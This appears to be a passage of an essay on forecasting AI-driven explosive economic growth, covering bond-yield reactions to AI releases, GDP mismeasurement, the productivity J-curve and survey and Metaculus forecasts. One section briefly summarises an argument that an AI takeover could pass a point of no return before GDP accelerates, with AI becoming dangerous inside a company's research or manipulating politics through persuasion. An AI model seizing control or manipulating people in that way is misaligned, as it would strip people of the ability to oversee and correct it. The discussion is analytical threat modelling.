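The evidence that expected growth raises real rates is mixed. Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. They found similar results using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But the longest of the four bond series, Britain's, starts in 1985, so by 2022 it covered fewer than two separate 20-year periods. Earlier studies, which mostly used shorter-term rates or other estimates of expected inflation, found a weak or even negative link.

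A more direct test is how bonds react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields before and after 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

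This is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, with θ at 2, the result implies that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of extinction or unlimited abundance by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might enrich people who own shares while the people who buy safe bonds expect to become poorer. The gains from AI might go to wealthy households that save a lot, or might improve the government's finances and make government bonds safer. The data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

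*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around releases of open-weight ones. If the two effects partly cancel out, overall rates could change little even when investors' expectations change a lot.

Other objections concern the theory itself. Uncertainty about future income makes people save more, which lowers interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that economic growth "is not really one thing". It can bring more of the same goods, but also new ones worth saving for. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 might save for it, even if they also expect to be rich by then.

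Competition for wealth could push interest rates up instead. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households whose share of the future AI workforce depends on their wealth when the technology arrives. In its main scenarios, one-year rates rise to 10–16%, compared with about 3% without the competition. Even the direction of the effect therefore depends on the model. The mild signal in Stanford's July update could reflect expectations about AI, government borrowing, or anything else that affects the demand for loans.

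### Better goods and new goods

Measured output may also fail to show a technological acceleration, because statisticians have to separate changes in price from changes in quality. If a computer costs the same as last year's model but is twice as good, real output should rise. Statisticians often record too little of this gain.

Nordhaus's best-known example is lighting, which he studied in the 1990s in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* He calculated the price of light itself rather than the prices of candles, lamps and bulbs. An ordinary 60-watt bulb produces 1,000 lumen-hours of light in a bit more than an hour. That much light cost about 40 cents from tallow candles in 1800 and about 0.12 cents from a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992. To buy it, an average worker had to work more than five hours in 1800 and less than half a second in 1992.

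The price of light fell more than 300-fold, but a conventional price index would have shown it rising three- to fivefold. Such an index would have overstated the price by a factor of about 1,000 to 1,600, because it tracked the price of each kind of lamp and missed most of the gain when people switched to a better kind.

Over 192 years, that error averages a little under 4% a year. If light accounts for 1% of spending, the error lowers measured growth by about 0.04 percentage points a year. An error of the same size in a quarter of all spending would lower measured growth by almost one point, which is as much as American TFP grew each year from 2000 to 2014.

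New goods can also change when progress appears in the statistics. Mobile phone service went on sale in the United States in 1983, but the official consumer price index did not include it until 1998, so it missed the early fall in prices. Free products are a bigger problem because GDP mostly counts goods and services at their market price. If an AI chatbot gives free advice that people used to pay for, measured output may fall even though people are better off.

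Hal Varian, then chief economist at Google, argued for such reasons that statisticians were missing an explosion of productivity in Silicon Valley. Nordhaus agreed that the figures understate growth in several industries, including mobile phones, but he also tested the claim. Businesses buy much of the technology industry's output. If a factory's software improves more than the statistics record, the factory produces more without any recorded increase in its inputs, and the gain appears as TFP growth in manufacturing. If Varian was right, TFP outside information technology should have been accelerating, but through 2014 it wasn't, at least not in a broad range of industries. This test can't detect gains that go directly to consumers, such as free entertainment.

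Mismeasurement can hide an acceleration only if the error grows. If true growth were always one percentage point higher than official growth, the official figures would still show every change in pace. Hiding a rise from 3% to 30% would require an additional error of 27 points a year. So mismeasurement could easily hide the beginning of an acceleration, or a large improvement in free services, but probably not explosive growth in food, housing, transport and medicine as well.

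### Industries that shrink as they improve

Even perfect measurement would give little weight to a fast-improving industry if people spent less and less on it, because national accounts weight each industry's growth by its share of spending. Suppose an industry starts at 4% of spending, and each year its price halves while people buy 50% more. In the first year it adds 2 points to total output growth. But spending on it falls by a quarter each year, so it adds only 1.5 points the next year and 1.1 the year after. If this continues forever, its contributions add up to only 8 points, although its output grows without limit.

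Nordhaus looked for this pattern in 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Categories whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed total growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year. But the combined share of six information industries, including telephones and internet services, rose while their prices fell. The overall effect has been small so far.

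As with TFP, this weighting suits a forecast of incomes, but it can hide very fast progress in a single field such as computing.

### Investments that pay off late

Businesses often have to reorganize before a new technology helps them. American factories could buy electric power from the 1880s, but at first many owners replaced a central steam engine with one large electric motor. The large productivity gains came mostly in the 1920s, after factories had put a separate motor on each machine and rearranged their buildings around the flow of work.

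The statistics can make such delays look longer than they are. Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their company asks five of them to spend a year redesigning production. Output falls to 95, and measured productivity falls by 5%, because national accounts treat most of this redesign as an ordinary cost rather than an investment. The next year all 100 workers make 120 units, and measured productivity rises by 26%. Actual productivity never fell, and the redesign raised it by 20%. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, and two colleagues call this pattern the productivity J-curve.

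If many companies did this at once, the economy would appear to slow down just before it sped up. The J-curve is therefore a good reason not to conclude from weak productivity figures that AI is useless. But it also makes a disappointing technology hard to recognize, since the early figures look the same whether or not the gains ever come.

Economic statistics can also overstate technological progress. Building a data centre adds to output immediately, whether or not the AI inside it turns out to be useful. A construction boom could therefore raise growth for several years before AI improves productivity, or even if it never does.

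### Whether to watch GDP at all

Kokotajlo's argument that an AI takeover could come before GDP accelerates doesn't depend on any of these errors. He is interested in the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much to prevent a disaster caused by AI. For example, a company might use powerful AI mainly for its own research, so the systems could become dangerous while still contributing almost nothing to GDP. AI could also damage politics through persuasion without raising GDP.

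Conversely, growth might accelerate for years while people remained firmly in control. Kokotajlo therefore prefers to directly forecast what matters for safety, such as the number of powerful AI projects and how widely people understand the risks.

That is a strong argument against using GDP as an alarm for AI takeover, especially because even a one-point rise in growth can take well over a decade to stand out from normal variation. It is a much weaker argument against using GDP to test forecasts of explosive growth, because those forecasts are about output. Without a measure of output, no one could show that a forecast of 30% growth by 2045 was wrong.

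GDP also has a long record, and people who disagree about AI mostly accept it. They are less likely to agree on early indicators. In the payroll data behind the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's employment figures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year since November 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. Among workers of all ages, it has grown by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2.0% in the least exposed. The decline among young workers could be an early sign of automation that the totals hide, because workers that age made up only 7.4% of employment in the sample. But other researchers attribute similar patterns to remote work, or find that some of them began before ChatGPT.

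The lab chose to track economic effects instead of earlier but more speculative signs, so its indicators will probably not show the start of any acceleration in AI research. Measures of AI capability and of how much research AI does are more useful for detecting that start, though they have their own problems. Output is the better test of whether the acceleration has spread to the rest of the economy, and by mid-2026 American output and productivity were still growing at ordinary rates.

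## Published forecasts and what they disagree about

Official statistics show no growth explosion so far, and extrapolations give dates as far apart as Roodman's 2047 and Nordhaus's 2100. Many forecasters therefore rely on judgement, weighing the historical record, growth models and the recent pace of AI to arrive at a probability or a date.

### Forecasts of growth

Davidson estimated a probability of at least 10% that explosive growth will occur this century, and at least 25% that growth will instead slow until the world economy takes about fifty years to double.

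For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast American growth under their own expectations about AI, and again under a "rapid scenario". In that scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

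The website Metaculus combines volunteers' forecasts. Its question *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow* (2020) asks whether output would then rise by at least 30% in any of the next 15 years. Another, *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020), asks when output will first be 30% above its previous peak. The page for Metaculus' *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?* lists growth questions that provide other estimates. On Manifold, traders bet play money on a similar event in *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*.

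| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | 2021 | world growth of 30% a year by 2100 | at least 10% | none |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | growth about ten times faster by 2100 | about 50% | none |
| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | US growth, 2045–49 | 2.5% a year | none |
| The same economists | 2025–26 | US growth, 2045–49 | 3.5% a year | rapid AI progress by 2030 |
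| AI experts, in the same survey | 2025–26 | US growth, 2045–49 | 3.0% a year | none |
| The same AI experts | 2025–26 | US growth, 2045–49 | 5.3% a year | rapid AI progress by 2030 |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | 30% world growth in a year, within 15 years | 58% | human-level AI |
| Metaculus | Oct 2025 | world output doubles in four years, before 2050 | 43% | none |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | first year of 30% world growth | January 2055 | none |
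| Metaculus | June 2026 | world growth in 2030 | 4.4% | none |
| Metaculus | June 2026 | world growth five years after human-level AI | 6.0% | human-level AI |
| Manifold | May 2025 | 30% world growth in a year, before 2035 | 25% | none |

No group in the survey forecast growth near 30%. Respondents also estimated the rate that growth had only a 10% chance of exceeding. For 2045–49 in the rapid scenario, the median of these estimates was 7.0% a year among economists and 9.3% among AI experts.

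These forecasts still imply faster technological progress. In the rapid scenario, economists expect TFP to grow by 2.5% a year in the late 2040s, twice the baseline rate of 1.25%. A decade of growth at 2.5% would contain about 20 years of progress at the baseline rate, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

Other economists' estimates are lower. Karger and colleagues cite a projection from the Penn Wharton Budget Model that AI will raise American output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. If productivity normally grows by 1.5% a year, those gains equal about one year and two and a half years of progress, respectively. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the near term. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expects it to add 0.4 to 1.3 points a year to labour productivity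 growth over ten years. In a 2025 poll of leading American economists, most agreed that AI would raise productivity but were unsure by how much.

The Metaculus forecasts are hard to reconcile. In June 2026 the median forecast for the century's highest growth rate was 11.3%, yet the median date for a year of 30% growth had been 2055. Growth was forecast to pass 6% for the first time in January 2053, which would leave two years for it to reach 30%. Different volunteers answer each question, and some questions have only a few dozen forecasters, so it seems best to treat each answer as a separate small poll.

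The range around the 2055 date is also very wide. Forecasters gave a 25% chance of a year of 30% growth by December 2035, close to the Manifold price, and a 25% chance that it would come after 2123 or not at all. The related forecasts listed with Metaculus' *Will a 8-year gross world product doubling complete before a 2-year doubling* (2022) include one on Christiano's question about the order of events, with a 57% chance of a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling.

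These forecasters have not clearly come to expect more growth as AI has improved. The 58% in the table, from a question by Matthew Barnett, was 57% a year earlier, in October 2024. The median answer to Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be the world's real average annual* (2024) fell from 9.4% growth in June 2025 to 6.0% a year later. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can.)

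### Forecasts of capable AI

The next table leaves growth aside, as far as the definitions allow, and lists forecasts of what AI will be able to do.

| Forecaster | Made | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | by 2021 | transformative or human-level AI | 50% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Davidson, from comparisons with past technologies | by 2021 | human-level AI | about 20% by 2100 |
| 2,778 AI researchers | published 2024 | AI outperforms people at all tasks | median 2047 |
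| Economists, in Karger and colleagues | 2025–26 | the rapid scenario, by 2030 | 14% |
| Superforecasters, in the same survey | 2025–26 | the rapid scenario, by 2030 | 13% |
| General public, in the same survey | 2025–26 | the rapid scenario, by 2030 | 18% |
| Metaculus | Nov 2025 | transformative AI | May 2042 |

The Metaculus date for transformative AI was December 2040 in September 2025 and May 2042 two months later. By February 2026 it was May 2040, according to a copy kept by the Longterm Wiki. These changes are small compared with the range of the November forecast, which gave a 25% chance of transformative AI by April 2031 and a 25% chance that it would not arrive before 2069.

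Forecasts from the same model can differ by decades when forecasters disagree about its inputs. *XPT forecasts on some direct approach model inputs* compares three sets of inputs to an Epoch AI model that uses trends in spending and algorithms to estimate when transformative AI will arrive. Epoch AI's own inputs give a median date of 2036, those from experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament give 2052, and those from the tournament's superforecasters give 2065. The superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6% to 11% a year, while Epoch AI used a range of 34% to 91%.

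How a forecast defines its outcome also affects how its probability can be used. Davidson reports Cotra's 80% both as the chance of human-level AI by 2100 and as the chance of transformative AI, which by her definition brings very fast growth. If the figure refers to human-level AI, a forecaster still has to multiply it by the chance that explosive growth would follow. Doing the same with a figure for transformative AI would count the uncertainty about growth twice.

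### From capable AI to explosive growth

To turn a forecast of AI into a forecast of explosive growth, a forecaster needs to estimate the chance that capable AI arrives by some date, the chance that it causes explosive growth, and the delay between its arrival and that growth.

Davidson got his 10% by multiplying the first two probabilities, which he put at more than 30% and more than one third. The table shows the same calculation with other inputs, using Cotra's 80% as the chance of human-level AI. The last column uses the 58% from Metaculus.

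| Chance of human-level AI by 2100 | If growth follows one time in three | If growth follows 58% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, Davidson's comparisons | 7% | 12% |
| 30%, Davidson's combined figure | 10% | 17% |
| 80%, Cotra | 27% | 46% |

The top and bottom rows are slightly too high, because AI that arrived in 2099 would leave no time for growth to speed up. Someone who doubts the second step would get a much lower answer from any row. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists in the survey put the chance of growth above 7% at no more than about 10%. If they put the chance of 30% growth at 1%, multiplying that by even Cotra's 80% would give less than 1%.

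Erdil and Besiroglu give a 50% chance that widespread automation happens and explosive growth follows. Karger and colleagues instead describe this estimate as the chance of explosive growth if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed. With an 80% chance of such AI, that reading would lower the chance of both to 40%.

Forecasts of when explosive growth might begin this century also depend on the expected delay between AGI and that growth. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected 3.4 years to pass between AGI and the first year in which world output rose 25% above its previous peak. They gave a 25% chance to a delay of more than 13.7 years, and a 25% chance to such growth coming at least 1.6 years before AGI.

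The next table gives estimates of the chance of explosive growth before 2050. They use the November 2025 Metaculus forecast of transformative AI as the chance of human-level AI, and assume that this probability rises steadily between the published points.

| Delay after AI | Chance that AI arrives early enough | If growth follows 5% of the time | If one time in three | If 58% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
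| None | 57% | 3% | 19% | 33% |
| 5 years | 52% | 3% | 17% | 30% |
| 15 years | 33% | 2% | 11% | 19% |

The assumed probability that explosive growth follows AI at all can change the result tenfold, far more than a five-year delay between the two, which has little effect. The date of AI's arrival also matters more than a short delay, since the three sets of inputs to Epoch AI's model give dates that span 29 years.

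The Metaculus forecasts are inconsistent by this test. If AI leads to explosive growth only 58% of the time, the total chance of explosive growth can't reach 50% until AI is 86% likely to have arrived. In the November forecast, AI was only 75% likely by 2069, but the forecast on the direct question was a 50% chance of a year with 30% growth by 2055. Explosive growth more than 15 years after AI, or without human-level AI, could explain some of the difference. People asked when something will happen may also give too little weight to the possibility that it never will.

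AI may keep improving after it reaches human level, which could shorten the delay. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from about 2012–13 that asked AI researchers how soon human-level AI would lead to machines far better than people at most professions. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years and 75% within thirty. For the thirty-year period, attendees of a conference on AGI gave 90%, while respondents from among the most-cited AI researchers gave 50%.

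### Disagreement about AI or about economics

Forecasters could disagree about growth because they expect different levels of AI, or because they expect the same level to have different effects. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that they disagreed mainly about the level of AI. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into parts. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16% of the variation, and disagreement about the likelihood of each level accounted for 0.3%. Nearly all of the rest came from individual economists' uncertainty about their own forecasts.

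Members of a second panel, surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid AI progress a higher probability, but their economic forecasts were about the same.

This result arises partly because economists expect rapid AI progress to have a small effect on growth. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and a quarter gave it 20% or more. If rapid progress adds one percentage point to growth, this 13.3-point gap changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If it added 27 points, taking growth from 3% to 30%, the same gap would change expected growth by 3.6 points. Disagreement about the chance of rapid progress therefore affects growth forecasts much more among people who expect such progress to cause explosive growth. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people could read the same scenario label and imagine quite different AI.

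The survey gives good evidence that these economists disagree mainly about economics. It doesn't show that the wider argument between economists and people who expect explosive growth is also mainly about economics.

### Bottlenecks and adoption

The survey's other answers may explain why respondents forecast so little growth from rapid AI progress. Workers now receive about 55% of American income. In the rapid scenario, economists expect them to receive 45% in 2050, and AI experts expect 40%. In models of explosive growth, machines replace nearly all labour and workers' share of income falls towards zero. Most respondents therefore seem to expect people to keep doing much of the valuable work, even when AI is better at most tasks.

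Economists also expect slow adoption. Generative AI assisted with an estimated 3% of American working hours in 2024. In the rapid scenario, economists expect that share to be 24% in 2030 and 62% in 2050, while superforecasters expect 33% in 2050. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, economists pointed out that electrification, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, the years needed to build power plants and data centres, an ageing population and trade wars.

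Models that assume faster automation give very different forecasts. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, simulated world growth reaches 12% a year when machines do 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive near full automation. This remains true with three complications added at once, including the pessimistic assumption that no worker who loses a task to AI moves to another. The result is a serious challenge to the view that bottlenecks must keep growth ordinary, but less of one to economists who doubt that full automation will come or expect it to take many decades.

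Energy is another possible bottleneck, and it can be forecast separately from output. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study, examines what would happen if AI progressed three times as fast, so that each year brought as much improvement as the previous three. The extreme effects it considers include world energy use halving or doubling in a year. On Metaculus, the median date for a 30% jump in energy use was August 2073, 18 years after the date for a similar jump in output. Taken literally, this gap implies that output could grow explosively long before energy use does, but it may mean little because only 40 people answered the energy question.

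### Regulation

Governments could slow AI down or speed it up. Karger and colleagues reminded respondents that regulation and social norms could delay the use of AI even after it became capable. Economists gave policy responses as one reason for their modest forecasts.

The economists didn't expect the policies in the survey to change growth much. The median forecast was that a tax on heavy AI electricity use would have no effect on growth in 2030, and that a federal programme spending 0.4% of GDP a year on AI would add 0.2 percentage points, or 0.3 in the rapid scenario. Someone who expects AI to multiply growth tenfold would probably expect a larger effect from either policy.

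### The weight given to history

Several economists in the survey doubted that a rich country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Davidson gives more weight to how growth has accelerated over thousands of years, repeatedly reaching unprecedented rates.

The information shown to forecasters may influence which past data they rely on. Karger and colleagues displayed recent data prominently next to each question and suggest that respondents may have relied on it too much. Davidson found a similar problem in an earlier survey of economists. Every respondent was 90% sure that world output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average through 2100. But the survey showed them growth rates only for the twentieth century, did not mention advanced AI, and had no direct question about explosive growth. The respondents also rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

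Metaculus questions may push forecasts upward. Asking whether growth will reach 30% makes that number seem worth considering, and people who find it absurd may not answer. The economists' survey also had a selection problem, since only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. Karger and colleagues adjusted the results for experience and location, which changed them little, but this can't correct for any special interest respondents had in AI.

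### How accurate the forecasters have been

Nobody has a track record of predicting explosive growth, because it has never happened. Forecasts of ordinary growth have been right so far, but they would have been right whether or not an explosion comes later. The available evidence on forecasting accuracy is mostly about AI, where some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred and others predicted slower.

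Early AI researchers were often far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

Recent forecasters have instead underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki's *XPT (Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament)* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI reached that standard in July 2025. One miss is weak evidence about a forecaster's overall accuracy, but other forecasts from the tournament were also too low. The superforecasters expected the largest AI training run in 2024 to cost $35 million, although Epoch AI estimated that spending had already reached $60 million in 2023. They also expected algorithms to become between 1.2 and 1.6 times as efficient each year, while Cunningham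 and colleagues later estimated a threefold yearly gain.

These errors are a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' date of 2065 for transformative AI, which depends on those inputs. The errors are weaker evidence against their growth forecasts, because a person can underestimate AI and still be right that the economy will absorb it slowly. Superforecasters also earned their title mainly in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, which provide little evidence about their skill at predicting growth in 2050.

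Economists in the survey expect growth of 2.5% a year in 2025–29, or 3.3% with rapid AI progress. These forecasts are too close together for actual growth to distinguish them. If yearly growth typically varies by 2 percentage points, a five-year average varies by about 0.9, which is more than the 0.8-point gap between the forecasts. The forecasts of AI progress are easier to check because the rapid scenario lists specific abilities for 2030, such as robots that can help in any home or factory.
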